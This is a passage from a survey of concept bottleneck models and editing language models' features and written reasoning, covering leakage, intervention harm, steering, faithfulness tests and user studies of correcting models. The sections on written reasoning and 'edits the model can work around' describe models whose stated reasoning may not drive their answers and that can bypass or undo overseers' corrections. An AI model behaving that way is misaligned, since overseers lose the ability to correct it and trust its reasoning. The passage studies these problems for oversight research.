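In the robot task, average accuracy was also a misleading guide to how much a person or program's corrections can help. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, which answers 80% of questions correctly on every concept, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now dated language model from Google. The model, working from a picture of each robot, was also right about 80% of the time overall. On the true rule's concepts and the annotators' list, the expert achieved 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model achieved 11%.

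Nearly all of the difference came from one concept, whether the robot has knees. The CBM's detector was no better than chance on this concept, so it was the one that most often needed correcting. The language model was also at chance on knees. It made up for this on other concepts, but the CBM needed less help with those. When the researchers replaced only the language model's answers about knees with the expert's, accuracy after up to one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Replacing the expert's answers about knees with the language model's lowered it from 88.6% to 84.0%. An overseer who has trouble with the same concepts as the model may therefore add little, even if she scores well overall.

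Some developers restrict the label predictor's weights to match what experts expect, which can also remove the benefit of a correction by accident. Since both types of robot can have knees, a developer might reasonably prevent the model from treating knees as evidence against one type. In this experiment, that restriction set the weight on knees to zero. Accuracy before corrections went up, because the label no longer depended on guesses about knees. But the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about 8 points to 1 or 2, because correcting knees, which had been the most valuable correction, no longer had any effect.

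### The case for leaving some leakage in

Despite these results, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice. Labels cost money, and nobody can name in advance everything that a diagnosis will depend on. A model without leakage or a side channel cannot use information that the list omits. It therefore makes more mistakes, and its explanations are no fuller, because they rely on the same incomplete list.

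Espinosa Zarlenga's main example again uses 22 bird concepts. The strict model, an independently trained CBM that leaks very little, was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional side-channel values was 73.3% accurate, predicted the concepts almost as well, and gained more from corrections. After enough corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model given all 22 true values. It also used the concepts in much the same way. He compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the strict model. He asks why the side-channel model shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict one does.

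He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra values hold everything the image reveals about the answer that the concepts leave out:

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), Y is the answer, Z the side channel, X the image and C the true concepts. Localisation means that the information about each listed concept is stored in the value that an edit replaces, so the edit replaces all of it and destroys nothing else. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error after every listed concept is replaced with its true value. Without that term, edits had little effect on the model with 500 side-channel values. He concedes that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful edits, because the label predictor may not use the values that people change.

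### Harm along the way

The most direct reply comes from Verghese and colleagues, a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga himself. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the change in expected loss:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the model's average loss once the concepts in S have their true values, and R_∅ is its average loss without edits. A positive η means that correcting those concepts made predictions worse on average.

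Sufficiency and localisation provably do not prevent a true correction from making a model's predictions worse. For any given amount, one can construct a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, but in which a true correction raises the expected squared error by more than that amount.

The proof depends on a side channel that can be interpreted only together with the encoder's own answer. To adapt the proof to knees, suppose a spur adds 1 point to the severity and fluid, which is not on the list, adds 3. The side channel is 1 if the encoder's spur value differs from the true fluid value and 0 if they match. The label predictor works out the fluid value by comparing the spur value with the side channel.

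Suppose a knee has both a spur and fluid, so its true severity is 4. The encoder misses the spur and outputs 0. This differs from the fluid value of 1, so the side channel is 1. The label predictor correctly computes that fluid is present and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is one point too low. The radiologist then corrects the spur value to 1. The side channel is still 1, which means fluid must differ from the new spur value, so the label predictor computes that fluid is absent. It predicts 1 + 0 = 1, which is three points too low. If the encoder is wrong about 10% of knees, correcting all its errors raises the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

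The theorem shows that correct edits can cause harm, but not how often they do. The harm has no upper limit because the omitted factor can carry any weight. In the theorem's construction, the corrections make the errors larger, but 10% of predictions are wrong both before and after. Still, the theorem shows that meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee that edits are safe.

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term also covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept, but a real user corrects a few and stops. Partial correction can produce odd combinations even if the concept list is complete. A user might change a bird's crown to black and leave a wrongly predicted white throat, giving the label predictor a combination that no real bird has.

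Verghese and colleagues therefore add a "monotonic" loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. During training, the program picks a random set of concepts, gives them their true values, corrects one more at random and calculates

max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

The result is zero if the extra correction helps or changes nothing. The penalty adjusts only the side channel and the label predictor, so training cannot reduce the penalty by changing the concept predictions.

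They tested this on birds with 80 lists of 50 concepts each, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With the earlier loss alone, 91.2% of these sequences passed through at least one harmful state, where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. With the monotonic loss added, 51.4% did. Accuracy before corrections was almost the same, at 78.2% and 78.1%.

The harm was small, however. Averaged over models, the largest rise in loss at any partly corrected stage was 0.0054 with the earlier loss and 0.0004 with both. If this is the logarithmic loss common in classification, a rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.800 to 0.796. A sequence counts as harmful if the loss rises by any amount at any of its many intermediate steps, which helps explain how 91.2% and 0.0054 can both be true. But each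 figure is an average over all test images, so gains on some birds could offset larger harm to others. We can also learn little about users from the random orders, because users would choose which concepts to correct.

In these experiments, less complete lists went with more harm, and lists in real use are likely to be incomplete. But the strict alternative loses so much accuracy with a short list that Espinosa Zarlenga's practical argument still holds despite the theorem. A leaky model can be the better choice for an overseer if its developers have trained it for partial corrections and tested it on the kinds of edits people will make.

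### Inputs unlike the training data

That check is harder for unusual inputs. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look different from those in the training data. The encoder gets several findings wrong, and its leaked or side-channel values are distorted too. In a strict CBM, a radiologist who corrects every finding removes the image's influence on the prediction, because the label predictor receives only the findings. In a leaky model, the distorted values remain after her corrections.

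Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, call this weakness leakage poisoning. They found that it prevented leading concept-based models from improving properly when a program corrected their concepts on inputs unlike the training data. Their design, MixCEM, learns to use leaked information only when it resembles what the model was trained on. MixCEM was more accurate than strong competing models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections.

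The robots with unlisted feet show a related failure. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a model that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves room for extra information. For robots with unfamiliar feet, a separate classifier trained on those robots could tell from these numbers, with 99% accuracy, whether the feet were pointed. Classifiers trained only on the familiar kinds of feet were 30% to 90% accurate, depending on the training run. The information had reached the label predictor in a form it had not learned to use, and correcting every listed concept did not raise the model's accuracy above that of the black box.

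Overseers are likely to be needed most on unfamiliar cases, where the encoder makes more mistakes. A correction curve measured on ordinary test images can therefore overstate how much edits to a leaky model will help in the cases overseers review.

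## Editing the features and written reasoning of language models

A correction to an image classifier can change a single label, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an edit inside it can affect every token that follows. A user who turns down a concept labelled "publishing" expects less text about publishing and an otherwise normal answer. Evaluating such an edit therefore means checking whether it has the effect its label describes and what else it changes.

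### Named concepts in a language model

The simplest designs classify text. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) puts a layer of named concepts between a language model and a linear formula that labels reviews as positive or negative. In its example, the user switches off the concept "overpriced", and 2,726 test predictions change from negative to positive. As the concept's name suggests, complaints about price no longer count, which suits someone who wants to judge product quality alone. But the edit doesn't correct the predictions, because a customer who complained only about the price was still unhappy.

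*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended the design to models that write text, with performance within 1% of ordinary models. A larger example is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts, which an automated pipeline drew from web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. At each position, a language model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from which it predicts the next token. Steerling splits h into three parts:

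h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is whatever is left. Each possible next token gets a score, and each part makes its own contribution to that score. If somebody changes the value of named concept i from a to b, the score of token y changes by

(b − a) × (K_i · W_y)

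where K_i is the concept's direction (its own list of numbers) and W_y holds the output weights for that token.

This layer is a much looser bottleneck than the one in Koh and colleagues' knee model. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the layer filters nothing out. The software must also keep ε at its old value during an edit, since a recomputed ε would cancel the edit exactly. Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off ε during training so that the model learns to rely less on it, and they report that the share of each prediction that passes through concepts grows as models get larger. But their measure counts unnamed concepts together with named ones, so a high share doesn't show that the concepts a person can read determine the decision.

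Steerling's makers steer it by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen one onwards, rather than by setting the concept's value. The change can therefore also reach the unnamed concepts and the remainder. To suppress a concept, they subtract its direction and also lower the scores of tokens associated with it. When they simply subtracted the concept's contribution to token scores, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". If "journal" has an alignment of +3 with the concept and "problem" has −1, subtracting twice the alignment lowers the score of "journal" by 6 but raises that of "problem" by 2. Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only positive alignments, which leaves the score of "problem" unchanged. This subtraction still lowers the scores of the same words whatever they mean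 in context.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested the more literal edit, which replaces concept values with chosen ones. They gave Steerling 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and searched its replies for keywords to see whether it had flagged the hazard. For each case they edited the 20 concepts that best separated detected from missed hazards of the same kind. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. The unedited model detected 47 of them.

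| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost | Detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to the high end of their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

All three edits reduced the number of hazards the model detected, and editing hazard concepts worked no better than editing random ones. Setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best of the five fixed values the researchers tried, although a user would expect the opposite from the concepts' names.

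Basu and colleagues blame the small size of the concept values, 99.92% of which were below 0.01. For the hazard concepts, the values in detected and missed cases differed by an average of only 0.002. If K_i · W_y is 5 for the word "urgent", raising a concept's value by 0.002 adds 0.01 to the word's score and raises its odds by about 1%. Setting the concept to 1 adds almost 5 and multiplies the odds by nearly 150, but it also puts the model in a state that was rare in training.

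Chance may explain many of the changes in the table. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and Basu and colleagues apparently left this randomness on for Steerling. The model detected 36% of hazards before any edits. If every case had been rerun with that chance of detection, about 30 missed hazards would have become detections and about 30 detections would have become misses. Editing random concepts turned 26 misses into detections and 29 detections into misses.

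Steerling also did poorly at the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Basu and colleagues call its concepts medical, but the list covers general text and may lack concepts that triage depends on. Their result is a reason not to trust a layer of named concepts without testing it, but it is weaker evidence about a model that can do the task and has a suitable list.

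### Fixed questions and a written rule

Typed decision models, in which a developer's rule acts on a language model's answers to fixed questions, make it much clearer what an edit will do. TypeSafe AI launched one such model, Jev, in September 2026, and OpenAI made a similar service generally available in October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Release*, lists the three types of question that both services offer: yes/no questions, choices from a list and scores. When he asked OpenAI's model whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0.

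For example, a company's rule might let an AI agent pay a refund only if the order exists, the customer has returned the item and the amount is below a limit. If the model wrongly answers that the item has not been returned, an overseer can change that answer to "yes", and the code pays the refund if the other two answers are also "yes". Changing any answer to "no" blocks the refund. The overseer can also read the rule.

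According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev evaluates each question in isolation, so editing one answer does not change the others, as in an ordinary CBM. If the model has misread the order, several answers may be wrong and the overseer must fix each one.

This matters most for rules with many conditions. Skirzyński and colleagues use the example of checking a completed Sudoku board, which is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. If a model judges each condition wrongly with probability ε, independently of the others, it rejects a valid board with probability

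1 − (1 − ε)^27

With ε = 1%, it rejects 24% of valid boards. In 87% of these rejections, exactly one answer is wrong, so correcting that answer is enough to change the output. In the rest, the overseer would have to correct at least two.

A written rule can also be less vulnerable to errors in the training labels than a learned one. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, a Sudoku model with the true rule built in lost no accuracy, while a model that had to learn the rule lost about five percentage points and a standard network lost about twenty. But a developer can write a bad rule or leave out a question, which creates the same gap as an incomplete concept set in a CBM.

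Rules can also use the model's probabilities directly, so the accuracy of those probabilities matters. A fixed list of options prevents Jev from inventing new ones, but it can still choose wrongly, although TypeSafe AI's founder writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that it "can't" hallucinate. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was 0.6 to 0.7. A rule that accepted every answer above 0.6 would therefore act on many answers that were more likely wrong than right. Islam reduced the calibration error by a third with a single adjustment fitted to 50 labelled messages. The test covers one task and comes from a software company's blog, so the figures may not carry over to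 other uses.

### Features inside an ordinary model

Most language models have no named concept layer. Researchers can look for readable features in them after training, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-describes the first one's hidden states. Finding and editing a feature takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its hidden state h at one layer for every token.
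2. Train the SAE to turn each h into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and to rebuild h from that list. A common training objective is to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|, where ĥ is the rebuilt state and λ sets how strongly to penalise non-zero features.
3. Read the passages in which a feature has its highest values, and give it a label such as "energy".
4. While the model writes, either hold the feature at a chosen value or add its direction d to the hidden state: h′ = h + αd, where α is the strength of the edit.

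*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models whose individual neurons are readable enough to edit without a separate sparse autoencoder. Amplifying the neuron for "work" in one of these models made it write much more about work when continuing the opening "Once upon a time."

But the label in step 3 describes the text that activates a feature, whereas an edit's effect depends on what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measured the two separately in Google's Gemma 2 models. Features with a strong effect on related output words were much better for steering than features that merely responded to those words in the input, even when the latter looked relevant to the concept. An overseer who picks a feature by its label could easily choose one that detects hazards but doesn't make the model warn about them.

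This distinction may explain part of a dispute about whether SAEs are useful for steering. *AxBench* (2025), a set of tests for steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replied that the features had poor labels. With labels based on annotated datasets instead of a language model's descriptions, SAEs steered substantially better than *AxBench* had reported. They still did not fully match prompting, which means asking the model in words to bring in the concept.

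An editing tool therefore has to beat prompting, which needs no access to the model's internals. Internal edits may have an advantage when someone tries to undo them. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compared prompts with internal edits as defences against users who try to override the system's instructions. Steering directions trained with the paper's own method did best overall. However, these directions come from training examples, so an overseer cannot look one up in a list of readable features.

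AxBench is also an imperfect guide to what overseers need. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts come from descriptions of SAE features rather than explicit definitions of behaviour, and that its prompts are not tailored to the concepts. AxBench tests whether a model can mention a topic on request, and success at that is weak evidence that an edit can correct a wrong decision.

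Whether an edit works also depends on its strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) varied this strength, α, and found that the range that worked differed substantially between concepts, prompts and methods. A strength that an overseer has tested on one case may therefore fail on the next. Edits to stylistic details such as emoji or punctuation succeeded much less often than edits to broader concepts. The raw success rate overstates what steering adds, because it includes successes on prompts that produced the desired concept without any edit.

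Basu and colleagues tried to correct missed hazards using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the 20 strongest to their average level in detected cases. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 detections. Doubling the values made no difference. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A weak SAE could also explain the result, because they trained it on only 400 cases and about 9% of its features were active on each token, which is not very sparse.

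A direction computed from the average difference between detected and missed hazards worked better. At a strength of 1, it fixed five misses and lost five detections. At a strength of 10, it fixed 19 misses and lost four detections, which raised the number detected from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. These counts leave out false alarms, so they can't show whether the model became better at spotting hazards or just more likely to raise an alarm. The keyword search also missed many warnings. A refined version put Qwen's detection rate before any edit at 73% instead of 45%, which suggests that about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards had in fact been detected.

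The information that the edits were meant to release may also be less complete than a classifier's score suggests. A simple classifier that read Qwen's hidden states scored 0.98 at separating hazards from harmless cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician's cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only a text's source would score 0.83.

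### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is easy to edit, but the model's answer may not depend on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this in versions of Anthropic's model Claude by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the written steps may have had little effect on it. If rewording alone changes the answer, the model may depend on something in the text other than its meaning.

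*LIFT* (2025) expresses the cutting test as a formula. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to r_n, the importance of everything from step i onwards is

log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_(i−1))

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose the full reasoning gives the answer a probability of 0.9. If cutting the text before step 3 lowers this to 0.3, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1, and the later steps matter a lot. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the difference is about 0.02. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was for show, because the first two steps may already have settled the answer. But it does mean that an overseer who edits the last step is probably too late.

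*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for the point in the text where edits have the most influence. It corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and checks the answer, then repeats this at other positions. Like earlier work, it uses only questions that the model first answered correctly. This is reasonable for studying how a model reasons, but an overseer needs to correct wrong reasoning, and a model that follows an inserted mistake won't necessarily follow a correction.

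An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have detected the inserted mistake and worked around it by going back to the question. An overseer would want the model to work around her own mistakes, but not to undo her corrections as if they were mistakes.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a more precise test, in which each edit leads to a known new answer. For instance, if 12 tickets cost £3 each and the buyer gets £6 off, the reasoning goes from 36 to 30. Changing the 36 to 38 should change the answer to 32. If the model answers 32, it followed the edit. If it still answers 30, it ignored or repaired the edit, and if it answers 27, the edit only disrupted its reasoning. A test that counts any change of answer would treat 32 and 27 alike, although only 32 follows from the edit.

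Some models follow their written reasoning closely. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) altered the written reasoning of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, two models that answer questions about sound recordings. The edits included rewording the text and replacing growing portions with dummy words. Rewording almost never changed the answer, and both models were highly faithful to their reasoning on every test. However, the researchers asked for a final answer directly after the altered text, and a model that can continue reasoning after an edit has more opportunity to return to its original conclusion.

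Part of the evidence on models trained specifically to reason at length comes from tests of whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that the model followed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that put hints about the user's preferred answer into multiple-choice questions. In that work, three such models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without this training. These tests matter to someone reading the reasoning to find errors, but they don't measure whether editing it would change the answer. The three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, and their results may not hold for newer models.

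### Edits the model can work around

Changing the input while holding an editable layer fixed can reveal whether a model has a way around that layer. If the output changes, it does. This can't happen in a typed decision model, because the rule never receives the input. It can happen in a model that writes out its reasoning, because the original question can still affect the answer directly, and in Steerling, because information can also pass through the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

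Developers can prevent a model from bypassing its written reasoning by giving the reasoning, without the question, to a second model that produces the answer. Editing a fact that the answer depends on is then much more likely to change the answer. However, the second model doesn't receive anything the reasoning omits, and as with leakage in image models, the text could still carry information that its plain meaning doesn't reveal. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a less drastic approach, which trains models to pass the information behind an answer through their reasoning instead of directly from the prompt. It reports promising results, but this training makes bypassing less likely without ruling it out.

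The difference matters most when an edit fails. If the overseer of the refund agent corrects an answer and the code still blocks the payment, she can read the rule and find which other answer caused the block. If she corrects a line of reasoning and the model repeats its original conclusion, she can't tell from the text whether it found a flaw in her correction or never used that line. Unless she can override the conclusion directly, she can only try another edit.

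## What people did when given the controls

When a program copies corrections from a dataset's labels, nobody has to decide which values look wrong. Some studies make this easy to overlook. *NeRD* (2026), for example, describes a "clinician intervention" experiment on skin images, but the dataset's labels supplied every correction. Few studies have let people edit the concepts, and most of those tested whether a model helps people with their own task, not whether people can supervise the model.

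### Clinicians and blackjack players

Jack Furby and three colleagues ran two of the earliest such studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", gave a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten. Each concept had a slider that ran from absent to present, and the model updated its diagnosis whenever a clinician moved one.

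Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 edits, and two of them made almost 60 of those. Judging from the averages, they edited in only 32 of the 120 cases. Fourteen edits changed the model's diagnosis.

About half of these edits were error corrections, which Furby and colleagues define as edits where the person changed the concept only once and left it close to fully absent or fully present. This definition depends only on how the slider moved, so some of the "corrections" may have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

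The other study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game without AI. In the other 14, a CBM suggested moves after reading the cards for concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players had a model whose suggestions were right 98.9% of the time in tests. The rest had one that was right only 81.3% of the time, because it had learned from aces and sevens of a different design. Of the 52 players who could edit the concepts, 23 did. They made 243 edits in about 60 moves, and 29 of these changed the suggested move.

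People's edits often made the concept values more accurate. Two measures of concept accuracy rose or stayed level after edits by the clinicians and by blackjack players with the less accurate model. The model's decisions mostly did not improve. Its diagnoses were generally no better or slightly worse after the clinicians' edits, and in blackjack only the less accurate model improved. Furby and colleagues suspect that people edited concepts that the model gave little weight. Leakage could produce the same pattern, and the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

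The clinician's final diagnosis affects the patient, whatever the model predicts. That diagnosis was correct in 78.6% of cases for clinicians who used the sliders and 78.0% for those who did not. If editing had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear 46% of the time (p = 0.46). All the clinicians could edit, so the study provides no comparison between editing and a plain second opinion.

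The blackjack study did include such comparisons. The table gives the share of moves that matched a strategy guide, leaving out the groups that also saw a heat map of the image.

| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts to read | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, but never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
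| Editable concepts, and edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts did better than those who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Editing was associated with higher accuracy when the model was less accurate. Players with the more accurate model would probably have done best by accepting every suggestion. Overall, players who edited were not significantly more accurate than players who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195). The study had about 13 players in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

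### Editing and agreement with the model

Editing was associated with less agreement with the model among clinicians and more among players. Clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's 81.8% of the time when they made no edits, and matched its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they did. The model was right in 70% of cases, so Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted it too much when they did not edit, and that editing helped them adjust their trust.

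Another explanation is that clinicians used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show that clinicians agreed with the model when it was right. With two possible diagnoses, a clinician who agreed with a random 70% of this model's answers would be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

The players do not seem to have edited because they disagreed with the model. When they edited, they had agreed with its original suggestion 76.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% in other moves. After the edits, they agreed with its final suggestion 83.3% of the time, an increase from 46 to 50 of about 60 moves. Some players may have learned something from the model, while others may have moved the sliders until it suggested what they already wanted to do. In the second case, higher agreement would not show whether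 they trusted it. Among the clinicians, agreement with the final diagnosis was still 65.6%.

Furby and colleagues also report a broader measure, which counts a match with any answer the model gave before, during or after the edits. On edited cases, it was 78.1% for clinicians and 86.7% for players. But extra answers can only raise it, and when there are only two diagnoses, one edit that flips the model's answer guarantees a match.

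The researchers suggest that clinicians relied on their own expertise and used the model as a second opinion, while less confident players followed it. They warn that editing can lead non-experts to trust the model too much, because the players' agreement with it rose without a significant gain in accuracy.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 participants. In one task, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished between two similar sparrow species. Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Participants were not told whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

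The researchers assigned participants to four groups. The first worked alone, and the second saw the model's label. The third saw the label and six concepts, such as "striped chest" for the birds or "time pressure" for the emails. The fourth saw the same information and could also click any concept to switch it on or off, which updated the label. The table shows the share of items that participants classified correctly.

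| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and no kind was significantly better than another. With sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people who worked alone, whether or not they could edit the concepts, but people who saw only the label did not. The direct comparison between editable concepts and labels alone was not significant (p = 0.637), so these results don't show that concepts work better than labels. Participants could also have scored 80% just by copying the model.

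Comparisons with unaided participants are less secure in the sparrow study. The researchers excluded 196 people for failing attention checks, and 130 of them came from the unaided group. But the results were the same when the analysis covered only the first 400 recruits, whom the researchers had assigned entirely at random.

An image-labelling study that Furby and colleagues summarise also found little benefit from added control. Participants who could choose which parts of an image the model should focus on were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions.

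The clearest sign that concepts help people reject a wrong answer came from read-only concepts. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label. People who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than those who saw only the label.

Being able to edit may also keep people from rejecting a correct answer because some of the listed concepts are wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues looked at cases where the model had named the right species but got up to two concepts wrong. As the number of wrong concepts increased, people who could only read the list tended to reject the correct answer more often, while people who could edit it did not. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), and neither group's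 trend was significant by itself.

### The third who never edited

About a third of the people with editable concepts never changed one (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). Participants were right more often on birds where they had made an edit (88%) than on other birds (79%). Editing made no significant difference with emails.

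The sparrow result may be due to self-selection. People who click on concepts may also look more carefully at the bird, and they might have scored 86% without the controls. Removing non-editors takes the least engaged people out of the group with controls, but the label-only group still includes its least engaged people because nobody can identify them. The figures imply that the non-editors scored roughly 77%, close to the label-only group's score.

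Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement with emails. Their detailed results weaken this argument. With sparrows, the estimated odds of a right answer were about 39% higher with editable concepts than with labels alone before the exclusion, and about 89% higher after it. With emails, they were about 15% higher before and 41% higher after. The email figure is not statistically significant, but both estimates rose, as self-selection would predict.

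An experiment could settle the question by requiring a random half of the participants to check every concept. On current evidence, editing may well help people who use it on an unfamiliar task with easily visible concepts, but developers cannot assume that adding the controls will produce this benefit.

### When most values are already right

Participants aimed their edits fairly well. They changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. However, a reasonably good model gets most concepts right, so even a low rate of unnecessary edits can produce more changes than a high rate of useful ones.

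If one concept in ten were wrong, then out of 100 concepts, participants would change 3.3 wrong ones (0.33 × 10) and 4.5 correct ones (0.05 × 90). With emails, they changed 22% of wrong concepts and 9% of correct ones, which would mean changing 2.2 wrong concepts and 8.1 correct ones.

| Per 100 concepts, 10 of them wrong | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts changed | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Correct concepts changed | 4.5 | 8.1 |
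| Share of edits that were warranted | 42% | 21% |
| Wrong concepts after all edits | 11.2 | 15.9 |

In both cases the list would contain more errors after the edits than before. In general, let q be the share of concepts that are wrong, h the rate at which people change wrong concepts, and a the rate at which they change correct ones. Editing makes the list more accurate only if qh is larger than (1 − q)a, which means

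q > a / (a + h)

This threshold is 13% for the sparrow rates and 29% for the email rates. At the 3.4% error rate of Koh and colleagues' bird model, the sparrow rates would give 1.1 warranted edits and 4.8 unwarranted ones per 100 concepts.

Both rates may change with the share of wrong concepts, although the example assumes they stay the same. People might check more closely if they keep finding errors and stop looking if they rarely find any. The rate of unnecessary edits may also fall with practice. Over their 15 games, the blackjack players edited correct concepts less and less, but kept making about two edits per move where the model had misread a concept.

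The example also treats every edit as a lasting change. Bogani and colleagues told participants they could click on concepts to explore how the model's answer would change, and counted an edit even if the person then restored the original value. An unknown number of the "unwarranted" edits were therefore experiments rather than mistakes.

Other apparent mistakes may reflect doubtful labels. When two of the researchers independently judged the concepts in the study's items, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, so a participant who changed a "correct" value may have had good reason. Even a real mistake may not change the model's decision.

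Professionals can do much better than the example suggests. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a Color Health system that works out which tests a cancer patient still needs before treatment. Like a typed decision model, it applies written rules to a language model's answers. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to questions about the patient's records. Clinicians reviewed 12,532 answers and changed 2.1% of them. Valid corrections made up 1.3% of all answers, and clinicians' own errors made up 0.1%.

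These clinicians were working in their own field, and the software showed them the sentences in the record that each answer was based on, so they could check it. But the company tested its own product, and a count of changes doesn't measure how many wrong answers the clinicians missed.

### Editors who are unsure

People who can only switch a concept on or off cannot express doubt. Yet even an expert cannot say what shape a bird's tail is if a branch hides it in the photograph. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each, using 28 features such as beak shape and wing colour. People could drag bars to spread their confidence over several values instead of picking one, for example 70% for a dagger-like beak and 30% for a pointed one. They gave 4,984 answers in total.

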